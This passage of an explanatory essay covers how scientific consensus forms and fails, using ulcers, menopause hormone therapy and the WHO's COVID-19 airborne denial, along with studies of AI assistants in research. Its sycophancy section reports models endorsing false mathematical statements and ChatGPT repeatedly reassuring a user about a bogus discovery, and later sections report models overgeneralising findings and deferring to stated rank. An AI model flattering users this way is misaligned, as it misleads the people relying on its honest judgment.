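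Sharing results helps here, but it can also do harm, because results vary by chance. If the better treatment happens to do badly in early tests and every researcher sees those results, they may all drop it, and nobody will then produce the data that would correct the mistake. When researchers see only some of the results, a few are likely to miss the bad ones and keep testing the treatment.

Zollman simulated 10,000 rounds for groups connected in different ways. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment most reliably. Groups in which everyone saw everything did worst. Stubbornness could help in the same way as seeing fewer results: when members started with very strong beliefs, the fully connected groups did best. But stubborn researchers who also saw few results often failed to agree at all. Variety helps when it lasts long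 enough for the group to test both options and then ends. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes that whatever keeps researchers apart can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenges the result, which depends heavily on the numbers used in the model. A short calculation shows one reason. If the treatments succeed 51% and 50% of the time, the worse one will come out ahead in about a third of studies that try each treatment 1,000 times. If they succeed 80% and 75% of the time, that will happen in fewer than one in 250 such studies. Early bad luck is therefore a serious danger only when the treatments are similarly effective or the studies are small.

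Ulcers are therefore an awkward illustration of the model, because the difference between treatments was so large that any decent trial would have revealed it. Radomski and colleagues add that Palmer's study cannot have ended a variety that had already disappeared, and that wide circulation also lets more people spot a mistake. They doubt that anyone will easily find a historical case that fits the model better. A simpler part of the model does match the history. Researchers who are sure a treatment is inferior don't test it, so they never find out whether they are wrong.

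AI assistants could reduce the variety of research that people pursue. If most doctors and researchers asked the same few assistants which line of work looked most promising, they would all be acting on much the same summary of the evidence. Switching to another assistant would restore little variety, because models' errors are correlated. Any line of work that looked slightly worse would lose its researchers, and with them the results that might have shown its promise.

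This would happen only under four conditions. First, people have to generate evidence by acting on the answer, as they do when choosing a research project but not when looking up a boiling point. Second, they have to follow the assistant's recommendation instead of their own hunches. Third, the assistant has to favour one option rather than describe several or suggest different ones to different people. Fourth, nobody can be rewarded for exploring, although funders and journals do reward novelty. An assistant could even encourage exploration by telling thousands of people about neglected work such as Lykoudis's trial.

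### When the user has the theory

A person with an unorthodox theory can now take it to an AI assistant at any time before approaching a conference committee, but the assistant may praise it too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model sycophantic. The company attributed this partly to the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

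BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tests something close to the situation of a user with a mistaken discovery. They altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked models to prove it. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Some of those answers may reflect a failure to notice the flaw rather than flattery, but either way the user gets a confident proof of something false. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics and may catch more of these errors, but skill at finding proofs doesn't guarantee that a model will tell users they are wrong.

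The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose conversations *The New York Times* examined in August 2025. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming uses. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He finally described the idea to Google's Gemini, which had not been part of the conversation, and it put the chance that the idea was true close to zero.

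Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tried something similar with gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that the LIGO observatory detects. They told a group of models that LIGO had recorded a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a journal article about it. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system, because the frequency would be too low. The trial was informal and reported without the models' names or a count. It did not measure sycophancy, because nobody asked the models whether the finding was sound. But people with a theory often ask for this kind of help, and they can easily mistake a polished draft for approval.

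In their main, more systematic experiment, they built two custom versions of ChatGPT, gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of mostly fringe physics, and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10. The altered versions almost always scored 2 or less, but the non-physicists on the team could not tell their answers from real physics. The low marks are unsurprising, because the altered versions were following their instructions. The ordinary scores are reassuring for someone who asks a plain question about settled physics, but someone who uploads their own manuscript and asks the assistant to build on it has created conditions closer to those of the altered versions.

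How much an assistant's agreement should count depends on how often it also agrees with people who are wrong:

odds after agreement = odds before × (share of right theories it endorses / share of wrong theories it endorses)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one outsider's theory in 1,000 is right, and that an assistant endorses 95% of the right ones and 29% of the wrong ones, borrowing the rate from BrokenMath. Its agreement multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. If long flattery has pushed the second figure up to 90%, agreement means almost nothing. (How rarely a challenger to expert opinion turns out to be right is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

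An assistant trained on the medical literature of 1983 would probably have told a neutral questioner that acid causes ulcers. A sycophantic one might have told Marshall that he was right, and it would have said the same to Rosenow about streptococci. Marshall's case became strong through tests that could have gone against him. Other laboratories grew the bacterium, and patients who took antibiotics stayed well while those on acid drugs alone relapsed. A user who wants that kind of evidence can open a new conversation, present the theory as a stranger's, and ask which observation would show it to be false. Someone then has to make that observation, preferably someone like Forman, who expects the theory to fail.

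## Hormone therapy at menopause, a consensus revised twice

The findings that changed doctors' minds about ulcers have held up. A 2002 trial of hormone therapy changed medical practice even faster, but doctors then spent two decades working out which women its result applied to.

Around age 50, a woman's ovaries make much less of the hormones estrogen and progesterone, and her periods stop. Hormone therapy replaces these hormones and relieves symptoms such as hot flashes. Estrogen alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus, so women who still have a uterus also take a progestogen, which is progesterone or a synthetic substitute. By the early 1990s, many doctors also believed the therapy prevented heart disease.

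### Why hormones seemed to protect the heart

That belief came mostly from observational studies, which compare people who chose or happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. The most influential was the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed a large group of American nurses since 1976 and found far less heart disease among those who took hormones. A 1998 analysis that pooled such studies, cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, found that women who took estrogen alone had 0.70 times the heart disease risk of women who took nothing, and women who took the combination had 0.66 times. Estrogen also improved cholesterol levels in short trials, and experiments on other primates suggested a benefit too. American hormone prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

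The studies were open to confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something besides the treatment that also affects the outcome. A woman who exercises, sees a doctor regularly and can afford a preventive drug is more likely to take hormones, and she is less likely to have a heart attack anyway. In general,

observed ratio = true ratio × (users' risk without treatment / non-users' risk without treatment)

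Suppose the drug has no effect on heart attacks. In this invented example, low-risk women have 20 heart attacks per 10,000 a year, and high-risk women have 60. If 80% of users but only 40% of non-users are low-risk, users have 28 heart attacks per 10,000 (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60) and non-users have 44. The ratio is 0.64, so the drug appears to prevent more than a third of heart attacks, and a larger study would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

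Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as smoking. One method gives each woman a propensity score, the estimated probability that a woman with her characteristics would take hormones, and compares users with non-users who have similar scores. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005) raises the question of whether propensity scores could have found and solved the problem. They could have done so only for measured characteristics.

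### What the 2002 trial found

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported the main results of such a trial, which the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) ran at 40 American centres. Between 1993 and 1998, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 joined. A daily pill of estrogen and a progestin (a synthetic progestogen) was given to 8,506 of them, and a placebo to the other 8,102. The mean age in both groups was 63, and 10.5% of each group smoked.

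The investigators had planned to follow the women for about 8.5 years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the safety monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms outweighed the benefits. In the table, the hazard ratio is roughly the rate of new cases on hormones divided by the rate on placebo.

| Outcome | Hormones, per 10,000 women a year | Placebo, per 10,000 women a year | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
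|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |
| Blood clots in the veins or lungs | 34 | 16 | 2.11 (1.58–2.82) |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) |

The breast cancer result can sound alarming or mild depending on how one states it. In relative terms, the rate was 26% higher. In absolute terms,

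extra cases = rate without treatment × (hazard ratio − 1) = 30 × 0.26 ≈ 8 per 10,000 women a year

RxFiles, a Canadian drug information service, converts this to one extra case for every 1,250 women who take the pill for a year. Over 5.2 years, that is about 42 extra cases per 10,000 women, or one in 240. The yearly figure is an average, and the two groups had similar numbers of breast cancers for the first four years before diverging.

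A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the absolute figure. If her own risk differs from the average, she can use the relative figure to estimate her own absolute figure. For example, if her risk of breast cancer without the pill were 15 per 10,000 a year, it would rise by about 4 per 10,000 with it, provided the hazard ratio was the same for her as for the women in the trial.

The trial refuted the protective effect much more firmly than it established harm to the heart. The investigators had checked the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The confidence interval adjusted for this runs from 0.85 to 1.97, which includes 1, meaning no effect, but excludes the 40% to 50% reduction in heart disease that earlier studies had suggested. As expected, the pill lowered harmful cholesterol, by 12.7% relative to placebo, but heart disease did not fall.

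### Which women the result applied to

After 2002, hormone therapy prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the label of every estrogen product, including vaginal creams, which release very little estrogen into the bloodstream.

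The investigators had advised only against using this pill to prevent disease, and they had not weighed the relief of hot flashes against the risks. But they also called the results "likely to be generally applicable to healthy women in this age range", because they had found no clear sign that the effects varied with age. The trial could easily have missed a real difference, though, because only a third of the women were under 60 and heart disease is uncommon at that age.

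Later analyses did find one, using an index of serious events that includes heart disease, stroke, breast cancer, hip fracture and death. According to a clinical summary from Skyscape, the combined pill caused 12 extra events per 10,000 women a year at ages 50 to 59 and 38 at ages 70 to 79. In a parallel WHI trial that gave estrogen alone to women without a uterus, the effect ranged from 19 fewer events per 10,000 in the youngest group to 51 extra in the oldest.

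The effects also depended on the drug. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a hazard ratio of 0.94 for heart disease, which is consistent with no effect, and 0.79 for breast cancer over 13 years. Applying a breast cancer warning based on the combined pill to estrogen alone therefore contradicted the trial evidence.

These age differences led to the "timing hypothesis", which holds that hormones are safer, and perhaps good for the heart, when started soon after menopause. The evidence comes from subgroups of trials designed to measure one overall effect, and results in small subgroups can differ by chance. Even in the youngest group, serious events were slightly more common among women on the combined pill than among those on placebo.

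Researchers also had to explain why the observational studies had been so far off. Confounding would have to be very strong to explain the error on its own. If the pill multiplied the risk of heart disease by 1.29, and users appeared to have 0.66 times the risk of non-users, then without treatment users would have had about half the risk of non-users (0.66/1.29 = 0.51).

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues showed in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008) that much of the conflict came from how researchers had compared the women. A study that compares current users with non-users can miss a woman who starts hormones, has a heart attack three months later and stops. The WHI trial counted such women, and about half of its excess heart disease came in the first year, when there were 43 cases on hormones and 23 on placebo. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health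 Study as if it were a trial, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not and keeping them in those groups even if they later stopped or started. This largely reconciled its results with the trial's. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) had already reported similar agreement after allowing for confounding and time since starting, although some difference remained for stroke.

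The popular explanation, that women who chose hormones were already healthier, is therefore incomplete. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, found that the women in the trials were also older and had more underlying disease than those in the observational studies. Both kinds of study showed more blood clots among women on hormones, but only the observational studies showed fewer heart attacks.

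The correction changed practice less than the original alarm did. *The 2017 Women’s Health Initiative study and use of hormone therapy* found that the updated WHI results published in 2017 made no detectable difference to hormone use among middle-aged women in Taiwan.

### The 2025 decision and the position now

In November 2025 HHS, the US health department, announced that the FDA would remove the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. HHS pointed out that the women in the 2002 trial were 63 on average and took a formulation no longer in common use. The FDA kept the boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining on products that deliver estrogen alone to the whole body. The new labels recommend starting whole-body treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA also dropped its advice to prescribe the lowest dose for the shortest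 time (White 2026, *Hormone Therapy in Menopause*).

By 30 October 2026 the FDA had approved new labels for nine products, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The latest labels still warn about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer, but outside the boxed warning.

Some critics object that the FDA held an expert panel in July 2025 but did not convene a formal advisory committee. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make the risks less visible to patients, such as those who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. Others dispute the benefits. A few months before the decision, Fugh-Berman and Mintzes (2025) argued in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy* that recent publications blamed menopause for dozens of unrelated symptoms and played down the treatment's risks. The Medical Letter,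 a drug bulletin, expects more younger women to take hormones and says long-term safety data on the products they commonly use "would be welcome".

HHS also went well beyond correcting the old warning, saying that women who start early may reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. The cardiovascular figure is about as large as the benefit observational studies suggested before 2002. Bass and Kasper (2026), in *Menopause Management*, support hormone therapy for symptoms but say that doctors should not prescribe it solely to prevent cardiovascular disease or dementia. HHS also called the trial's increase in breast cancer statistically non-significant. This is true of the simple confidence interval, which just touches 1.00, but the test the monitoring board used had clearly passed its limit.

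In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists updated its guidance on menopause symptoms for the first time since 2014. NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026) quotes a co-author of the guidance as saying that hormone therapy is "probably the best option" for women with symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of their last period. Women who have had blood clots, a stroke, a heart attack or certain cancers should avoid it. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, a co-author of the 2008 reanalysis, told the Associated Press that other medical organisations give similar advice (ABC News, *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, 2026). Specialists now seem to agree about treating hot flashes in the first group, but not about using hormones to protect the heart.

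### Whether AI models drop the limits

The statement "hormone therapy causes heart disease" generalises a result about one pill, in women with an average age of 63, to every product and every woman. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models generalise results this way. They collected ten models' summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, 4,900 summaries in all. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many people it applied to, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a model as overgeneralising if its summary included a broad conclusion that the original did not contain.

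Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, but they did not test this. They also suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training. Making the model choose words less randomly cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat products do not offer that setting.

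Some of the headline figures on AI summaries need the same care as the 26% for breast cancer. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but that figure is an odds ratio. Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries, so the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain them. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries did differ significantly, but Claude 3.7's rate of broad conclusions was only one percentage point lower.

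Many of the changes they counted are also harmless. One model wrote that coffee "does not" cause more irregular heartbeats where the original said "did not", which would mislead few readers. LLaMA 3.3 made a more serious change to a study which found that specific doses of a diabetes drug improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The study that counted these changes does not show how many were this serious.

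Specialists who summarized the full articles for other doctors did better than the models. Their summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Journalists and press officers might have done worse than the specialists.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The problem may persist, since even GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes failed to fully apply revised medical guidelines when Zeng and colleagues supplied the new evidence. But this support is indirect, because their test did not measure how often models stretch a study's conclusions.

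### What a good answer should state

A good answer about a treatment includes whom the evidence covers, how large and how certain the effect is, and when the advice was current. If a healthy 52-year-old woman asks an assistant about hormones for hot flashes, it could tell her that, as of late 2026, medical guidelines support them for women who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause and have no reason to avoid them.

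Bass and Kasper advise doctors that hormone therapy reduces hot flashes by about 75% in most patients, compared with 20% to 60% for most non-hormonal drugs. They report that 59 in 1,000 women develop breast cancer between the ages of 50 and 69, and that five years of combined therapy raises this to 79. They give 69 for estrogen alone, but the WHI trial found fewer breast cancers on estrogen alone, so the assistant should present that figure as uncertain. It should also say that nobody yet knows whether hormones help with brain fog.

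A woman of 68 who asks the same question needs a different answer, because starting hormones adds more risk at her age. The date matters because an assistant may repeat outdated advice, and an undated answer could come from the 2002 warnings or the 2025 press release. Users can ask for these details. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test such a request, but asking "How old were the women in the study?" at least gives the model a more specific task than telling it to be accurate.

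## The WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published a copy as WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2024). The WHO said that the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air, and told people to keep a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. The virus does spread through the air, and some scientists were already saying so. The WHO did not amend its main document on transmission until December 2021. Bad advice on infant sleep lasted far longer, for decades, but in a pandemic people needed the correct answer within weeks.

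### How long a droplet stays up

Stokes's law, which Millikan used to work out the size of his oil drops, also gives the time a small droplet takes to fall through still air:

*t* = 18η*h* / (ρ*gd*²)

Here *h* is the height, *d* the droplet's diameter, ρ its density and η the viscosity of air. Because the diameter is squared, a droplet half as wide takes four times as long to land. A water droplet 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) across falls 1.5 metres to the floor in about five seconds. A 10-micrometre droplet takes eight minutes, and a 5-micrometre droplet about half an hour.

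Morawska and Milton (2020) point out in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* that ordinary indoor air currents would carry a 5-micrometre droplet tens of metres before it landed. Droplets also shrink as they evaporate, and people exhale them in a warm, turbulent cloud that keeps them in the air.

The WHO was therefore right that droplets of 100 micrometres are too heavy to float, but wrong to treat droplets of 10 the same way. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a WHO scientific brief dated 29 March, defines particles larger than 5 to 10 micrometres as "respiratory droplets" and limits airborne transmission to particles under 5. The WHO added these sizes after the 27 March version, citing its own guideline from 2014.

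### Where the 5-micrometre line came from

In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced the citations behind the 5-micrometre line. Many led back to William Wells, an American who studied airborne infection with Mildred Wells in the 1930s. But Wells did not mention 5 micrometres in his 1934 papers. He compared how fast droplets fall with how fast they dry out, and put the boundary at about 100 micrometres, above which droplets land while still wet. Smaller ones dry into specks that float.

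The figure of 5 micrometres seems to come from research on a different question. In the 1930s and 1940s, studies of industrial hygiene suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 micrometres reach the deepest part of the lungs. This mattered for tuberculosis, which became the standard example of an airborne disease. Health officials then apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. Randall and colleagues found no text that explicitly makes this connection, so this account is a reconstruction, but it explains why the number is wrong by a factor of about 20. The virus that causes COVID-19 can infect cells throughout the airways, so it doesn't need to reach the deep lung.

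The chain of citations did end in real evidence, as Hardwig says such chains must, but doctors were using evidence about lungs to answer a question about air.

Public health experts also had a historical reason to dislike airborne theories. In the 19th century many doctors blamed disease on "miasma", or bad air, an idea that the discovery of germs discredited. Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued in 1910 that diseases spread by close contact and that talk of infected air would distract people from preventing such contact. Doctors also misremembered the experiments of Carl Flügge's group in Germany as showing that droplets fall within a metre or two. Flügge's colleagues had people rinse their mouths with harmless bacteria and then speak, cough or sneeze near dishes of nutrient jelly. They found bacteria about 2 metres from the speakers and 9 metres from the sneezers.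 In a later version, a man recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and bacteria grew on plates more than 21 metres away.

Specialists had made the same mistake before. Alexander Langmuir, the first chief of epidemiology at the agency that became the CDC, said in 1951 that nobody had yet proved that airborne infection was important in nature. About a decade later, an experiment with guinea pigs in a tuberculosis ward showed that the disease spreads through the air. In the 1980s Langmuir conceded that Wells had been right about measles too.

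### The WHO's reasons and the replies

The WHO gave reasons in its March brief. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. Some hospitals had tested the air around patients and found no trace of the virus. In a laboratory, the virus had survived for three hours in fine particles, but the WHO objected that the powerful machine producing them did not resemble a cough. It also noted that genetic material from a virus can remain in the air after the virus is no longer infectious.

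These would have been fair reasons to call airborne spread unproven. The brief was more cautious than the post. It said airborne spread was possible during procedures such as inserting a breathing tube. It also acknowledged that the American and European disease agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, so its readers would have learned that official bodies disagreed.

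Part of the trouble was the word "airborne", which in hospitals calls for respirators and other special precautions. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) recounts that the WHO's director-general called the virus airborne at a press conference in February 2020, then apologised for using "the military word". The researchers suggest that the droplet theory appealed to officials because it made a worldwide shortage of protective equipment less urgent and reduced the risk of panic. This is plausible, but they inferred it from public documents and interviewed no one. The WHO's March post also warned that people within a metre could catch the disease by "breathing in the virus", which a physicist would call infection through the air.

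The WHO's worst error was its reasoning about distance. Most people who caught the virus had been close to someone infected, and the WHO took this as evidence of droplet transmission. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person exhaling them, as smoke is near a smoker. Closeness would be dangerous under either theory, so the observation does little to show which is right. The Chinese case reports have a similar weakness, because contact tracing cannot show whether a large droplet or a small one infected someone standing nearby.

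Morawska and Milton published their commentary as an open letter in July 2020, with the support of 239 scientists. One of their examples came from a restaurant in China, where an infected diner had apparently passed the virus to people at other tables, although video showed no direct or indirect contact between them. Morawska and Milton called the evidence for airborne spread "admittedly incomplete", but said the evidence for large droplets and surfaces was just as incomplete. This seems to me their best argument, because the WHO was demanding proof of one route while basing its advice on others that nobody had proved either. Opening windows was also an easy precaution to take before the evidence was complete.

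The WHO responded that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage. Three days after the letter appeared, the WHO published a new brief in which it said that spread through ordinary breathing, speaking and coughing "has not been demonstrated". Members of its advisory group then defended the droplet theory in a journal article. MacIntyre and Ananda-Rajah (2020) replied in *Scientific evidence supports aerosol transmission of SARS-COV-2*, accusing them of shifting the standard of proof. They wrote that sceptics had first denied airborne spread, then asked whether the genetic material in the air was infectious and, once researchers had found live virus there, whether there was enough of it.

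By April 2021 critics could list ten lines of evidence that COVID-19 was airborne. People in quarantine hotels had infected others in adjacent rooms they never met, and animals had caught the virus from animals in separate cages connected only by an air duct. These cases show that airborne spread is possible but not that it is common. Better evidence that it is common is that the virus spreads more indoors than outdoors and that ventilation reduces its spread. Heavy droplets fall equally fast indoors and outdoors, so they would not explain the difference. In response to negative air samples, critics pointed out that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air either, though both are airborne.

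### How the WHO changed its position

The WHO first publicly acknowledged the importance of airborne transmission in October 2020, according to Nogrady (2024), but did not add it to its official document on transmission until December 2021. It published advice on ventilating buildings in March 2021, but most of its guidance still focused on droplets. Soumya Swaminathan, who had just left her post as the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that it should have called the virus airborne "much much earlier" on the available evidence, as quoted in Doctors in Unite's *Where's the evidence, Dr Nabarro?* (2023). In April 2024 the WHO published new terminology that drops the size cut-off and calls everything infectious that people breathe or cough out "infectious respiratory particles".

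Meanwhile, officials put effort into the wrong precautions. British Columbia closed playgrounds and disabled the buttons at pedestrian crossings. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that in one part of the province, school officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them for air. Some researchers say that recognizing airborne spread earlier could have saved lives, but the number is hard to estimate. Japan acted on airborne spread early and had far fewer deaths than Western countries, but it also had strict border controls and unusually thorough contact tracing.

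### Which experts the WHO asked

The WHO's advisory committee on infection control had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission, according to Randall and colleagues. Most members were distinguished hospital doctors trained in infectious diseases, who knew far more than an engineer about treating infected patients. But how far a droplet travels is a question of physics, and an aerosol scientist could have spotted the problem with the 5-micrometre threshold in a few minutes.

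"Trust the consensus" is harder advice to follow than it sounds, because the consensus depends on who counts as a qualified specialist. Infection-control doctors mostly thought COVID-19 spread through droplets, while the aerosol scientists who spoke up mostly thought it was airborne. A person could ask a dozen eminent doctors, hear the same answer from each, and not realise that another field had better evidence.

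A labour tribunal in Quebec had to choose between the two camps. In April 2020, nurses there had asked for N95 respirators, which filter fine particles. In June the province's director of public health barred health workers from using them except during a few procedures, although the army had issued them to soldiers sent into care homes. In March 2021 the tribunal found for the nurses. The judge criticised one of the employer's experts for using fallacies and another for not knowing about important recent research. Then 109 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses with backgrounds in infectious disease, wrote a public letter disputing the science in the ruling. The judge could not have settled the science alone, but could tell which experts had kept up with the evidence and answered the other side's points.

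The WHO's critics wrote much of the history of this episode. *How did we get here* has five authors, two of whom had helped to draft the open letter, and Greenhalgh and colleagues say that they had already argued for airborne spread elsewhere. The critics' account of the WHO's motives therefore deserves more caution than their physics, which anyone can check with the formula for falling droplets.

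### When platforms enforced the official position

In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything contradicting the WHO's recommendations would violate the site's policy. The written rules that followed prohibited claims about treatment, prevention, diagnosis and transmission that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Read literally, they prohibited the claim that the virus was airborne. It is unclear whether YouTube removed any video for that reason alone. Wojcicki's examples were much cruder, such as the claim that vitamin C or turmeric would cure the disease.

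There is clearer evidence that the denial affected posts on Facebook. In April 2020 the Philippine news site Rappler examined a viral graphic that said COVID-19 was "confirmed as airborne" and that everyone should wear a mask. Rappler rated the claim false because the WHO still said otherwise. Facebook's monitoring tool had flagged at least six posts containing the graphic, and Facebook generally showed posts rated false to fewer people. "Confirmed" was an exaggeration at the time, but the graphic was closer to the truth than the WHO's post.

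VERA Files, another Philippine fact-checker, handled a similar claim better. President Rodrigo Duterte had told Filipinos to stay at home because the virus was in the air. The site said that his claim needed context and quoted the exceptions in the WHO's brief. Although Duterte was right about the air, he was not a reliable source on the pandemic. In one of the same speeches, he wrongly said that China had the highest death toll in the world.

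A fact-check that relies on the WHO adds another web page but no new evidence. If platforms also hide posts that disagree, the text left for people to read and for language models to learn from will make specialists seem more unanimous than they are.

### Whether models follow rank

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how much an expert's title sways a model. Eleven models answered exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question was followed by a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. These suggestions came without reasons, and some were wrong.

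Answers generally shifted more as the stated rank rose. The table shows the accuracy of one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on a set of medical questions. Without any suggestion, it got 54.3% right.

| Who made the suggestion | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
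| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model did worse when a first-year student suggested the right answer than when the student suggested a wrong one, as if the student's support counted against an option. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer without giving reasons, the model missed many questions it would otherwise have got right.

The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured this with entropy:

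*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to each option. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one option gets nearly all of the probability. Entropy fell by 0.261 after a wrong suggestion from a physician but rose by 0.131 after one from a first-year student. More than four-fifths of the answers after the physician's wrong suggestion were wrong, so most of the added confidence probably went to wrong answers.

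Following a physician can still be reasonable. If physicians are right on a share *p* of questions, the model's accuracy with their suggestions is 92.4*p* + 18.7(1 − *p*) percent. This exceeds 54.3% whenever *p* is above about 48%, assuming that the questions physicians get wrong are no harder for the model than the rest. Real physicians are probably right more often than that, so deferring to them would raise this model's accuracy on average but lower it sharply when they were wrong. In much the same way, people who believed the WHO in 2020 were probably better off on average for trusting it but were badly misled when it was wrong.

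The study is weaker evidence about today's leading assistants, because none of its models had more than 32 billion parameters. Mammen and colleagues also read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters instead of letting the model write out its reasoning. Two of the four "reasoning" models scored 26% and 28% on these medical questions before any suggestion, barely better than guessing among four options. Their susceptibility is therefore little evidence of how such models behave when they can reason through a problem.

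*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, similarly found that models accepted false medical claims more often when the prompt attributed them to a senior doctor.

Models can also judge sources by their track record, which is a better guide than rank. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on an invented village where two people forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five also trusted that forecaster more on other natural explanations, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, by 18 to 30 points. They gave the forecaster almost no extra trust on claims about spirits.

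The forecaster's stated method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave the record less weight on natural explanations, although the record was identical. That is reasonable up to a point, since a method can indicate whether success will carry over to a new question. But the models had 20 weeks of results and only the forecaster's word about the method.

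In another of Guan's experiments, models rated meaningless statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible even when the statements used New Age language. Most models favored the spiritual leader for those statements but the physicist when the same sentences used terms such as "entropy", so they were matching the speaker to the vocabulary. Guan did not test a case like COVID-19, but this matching could mislead a model there, because whether the virus was airborne sounded like a medical question even though the disputed part was physics.

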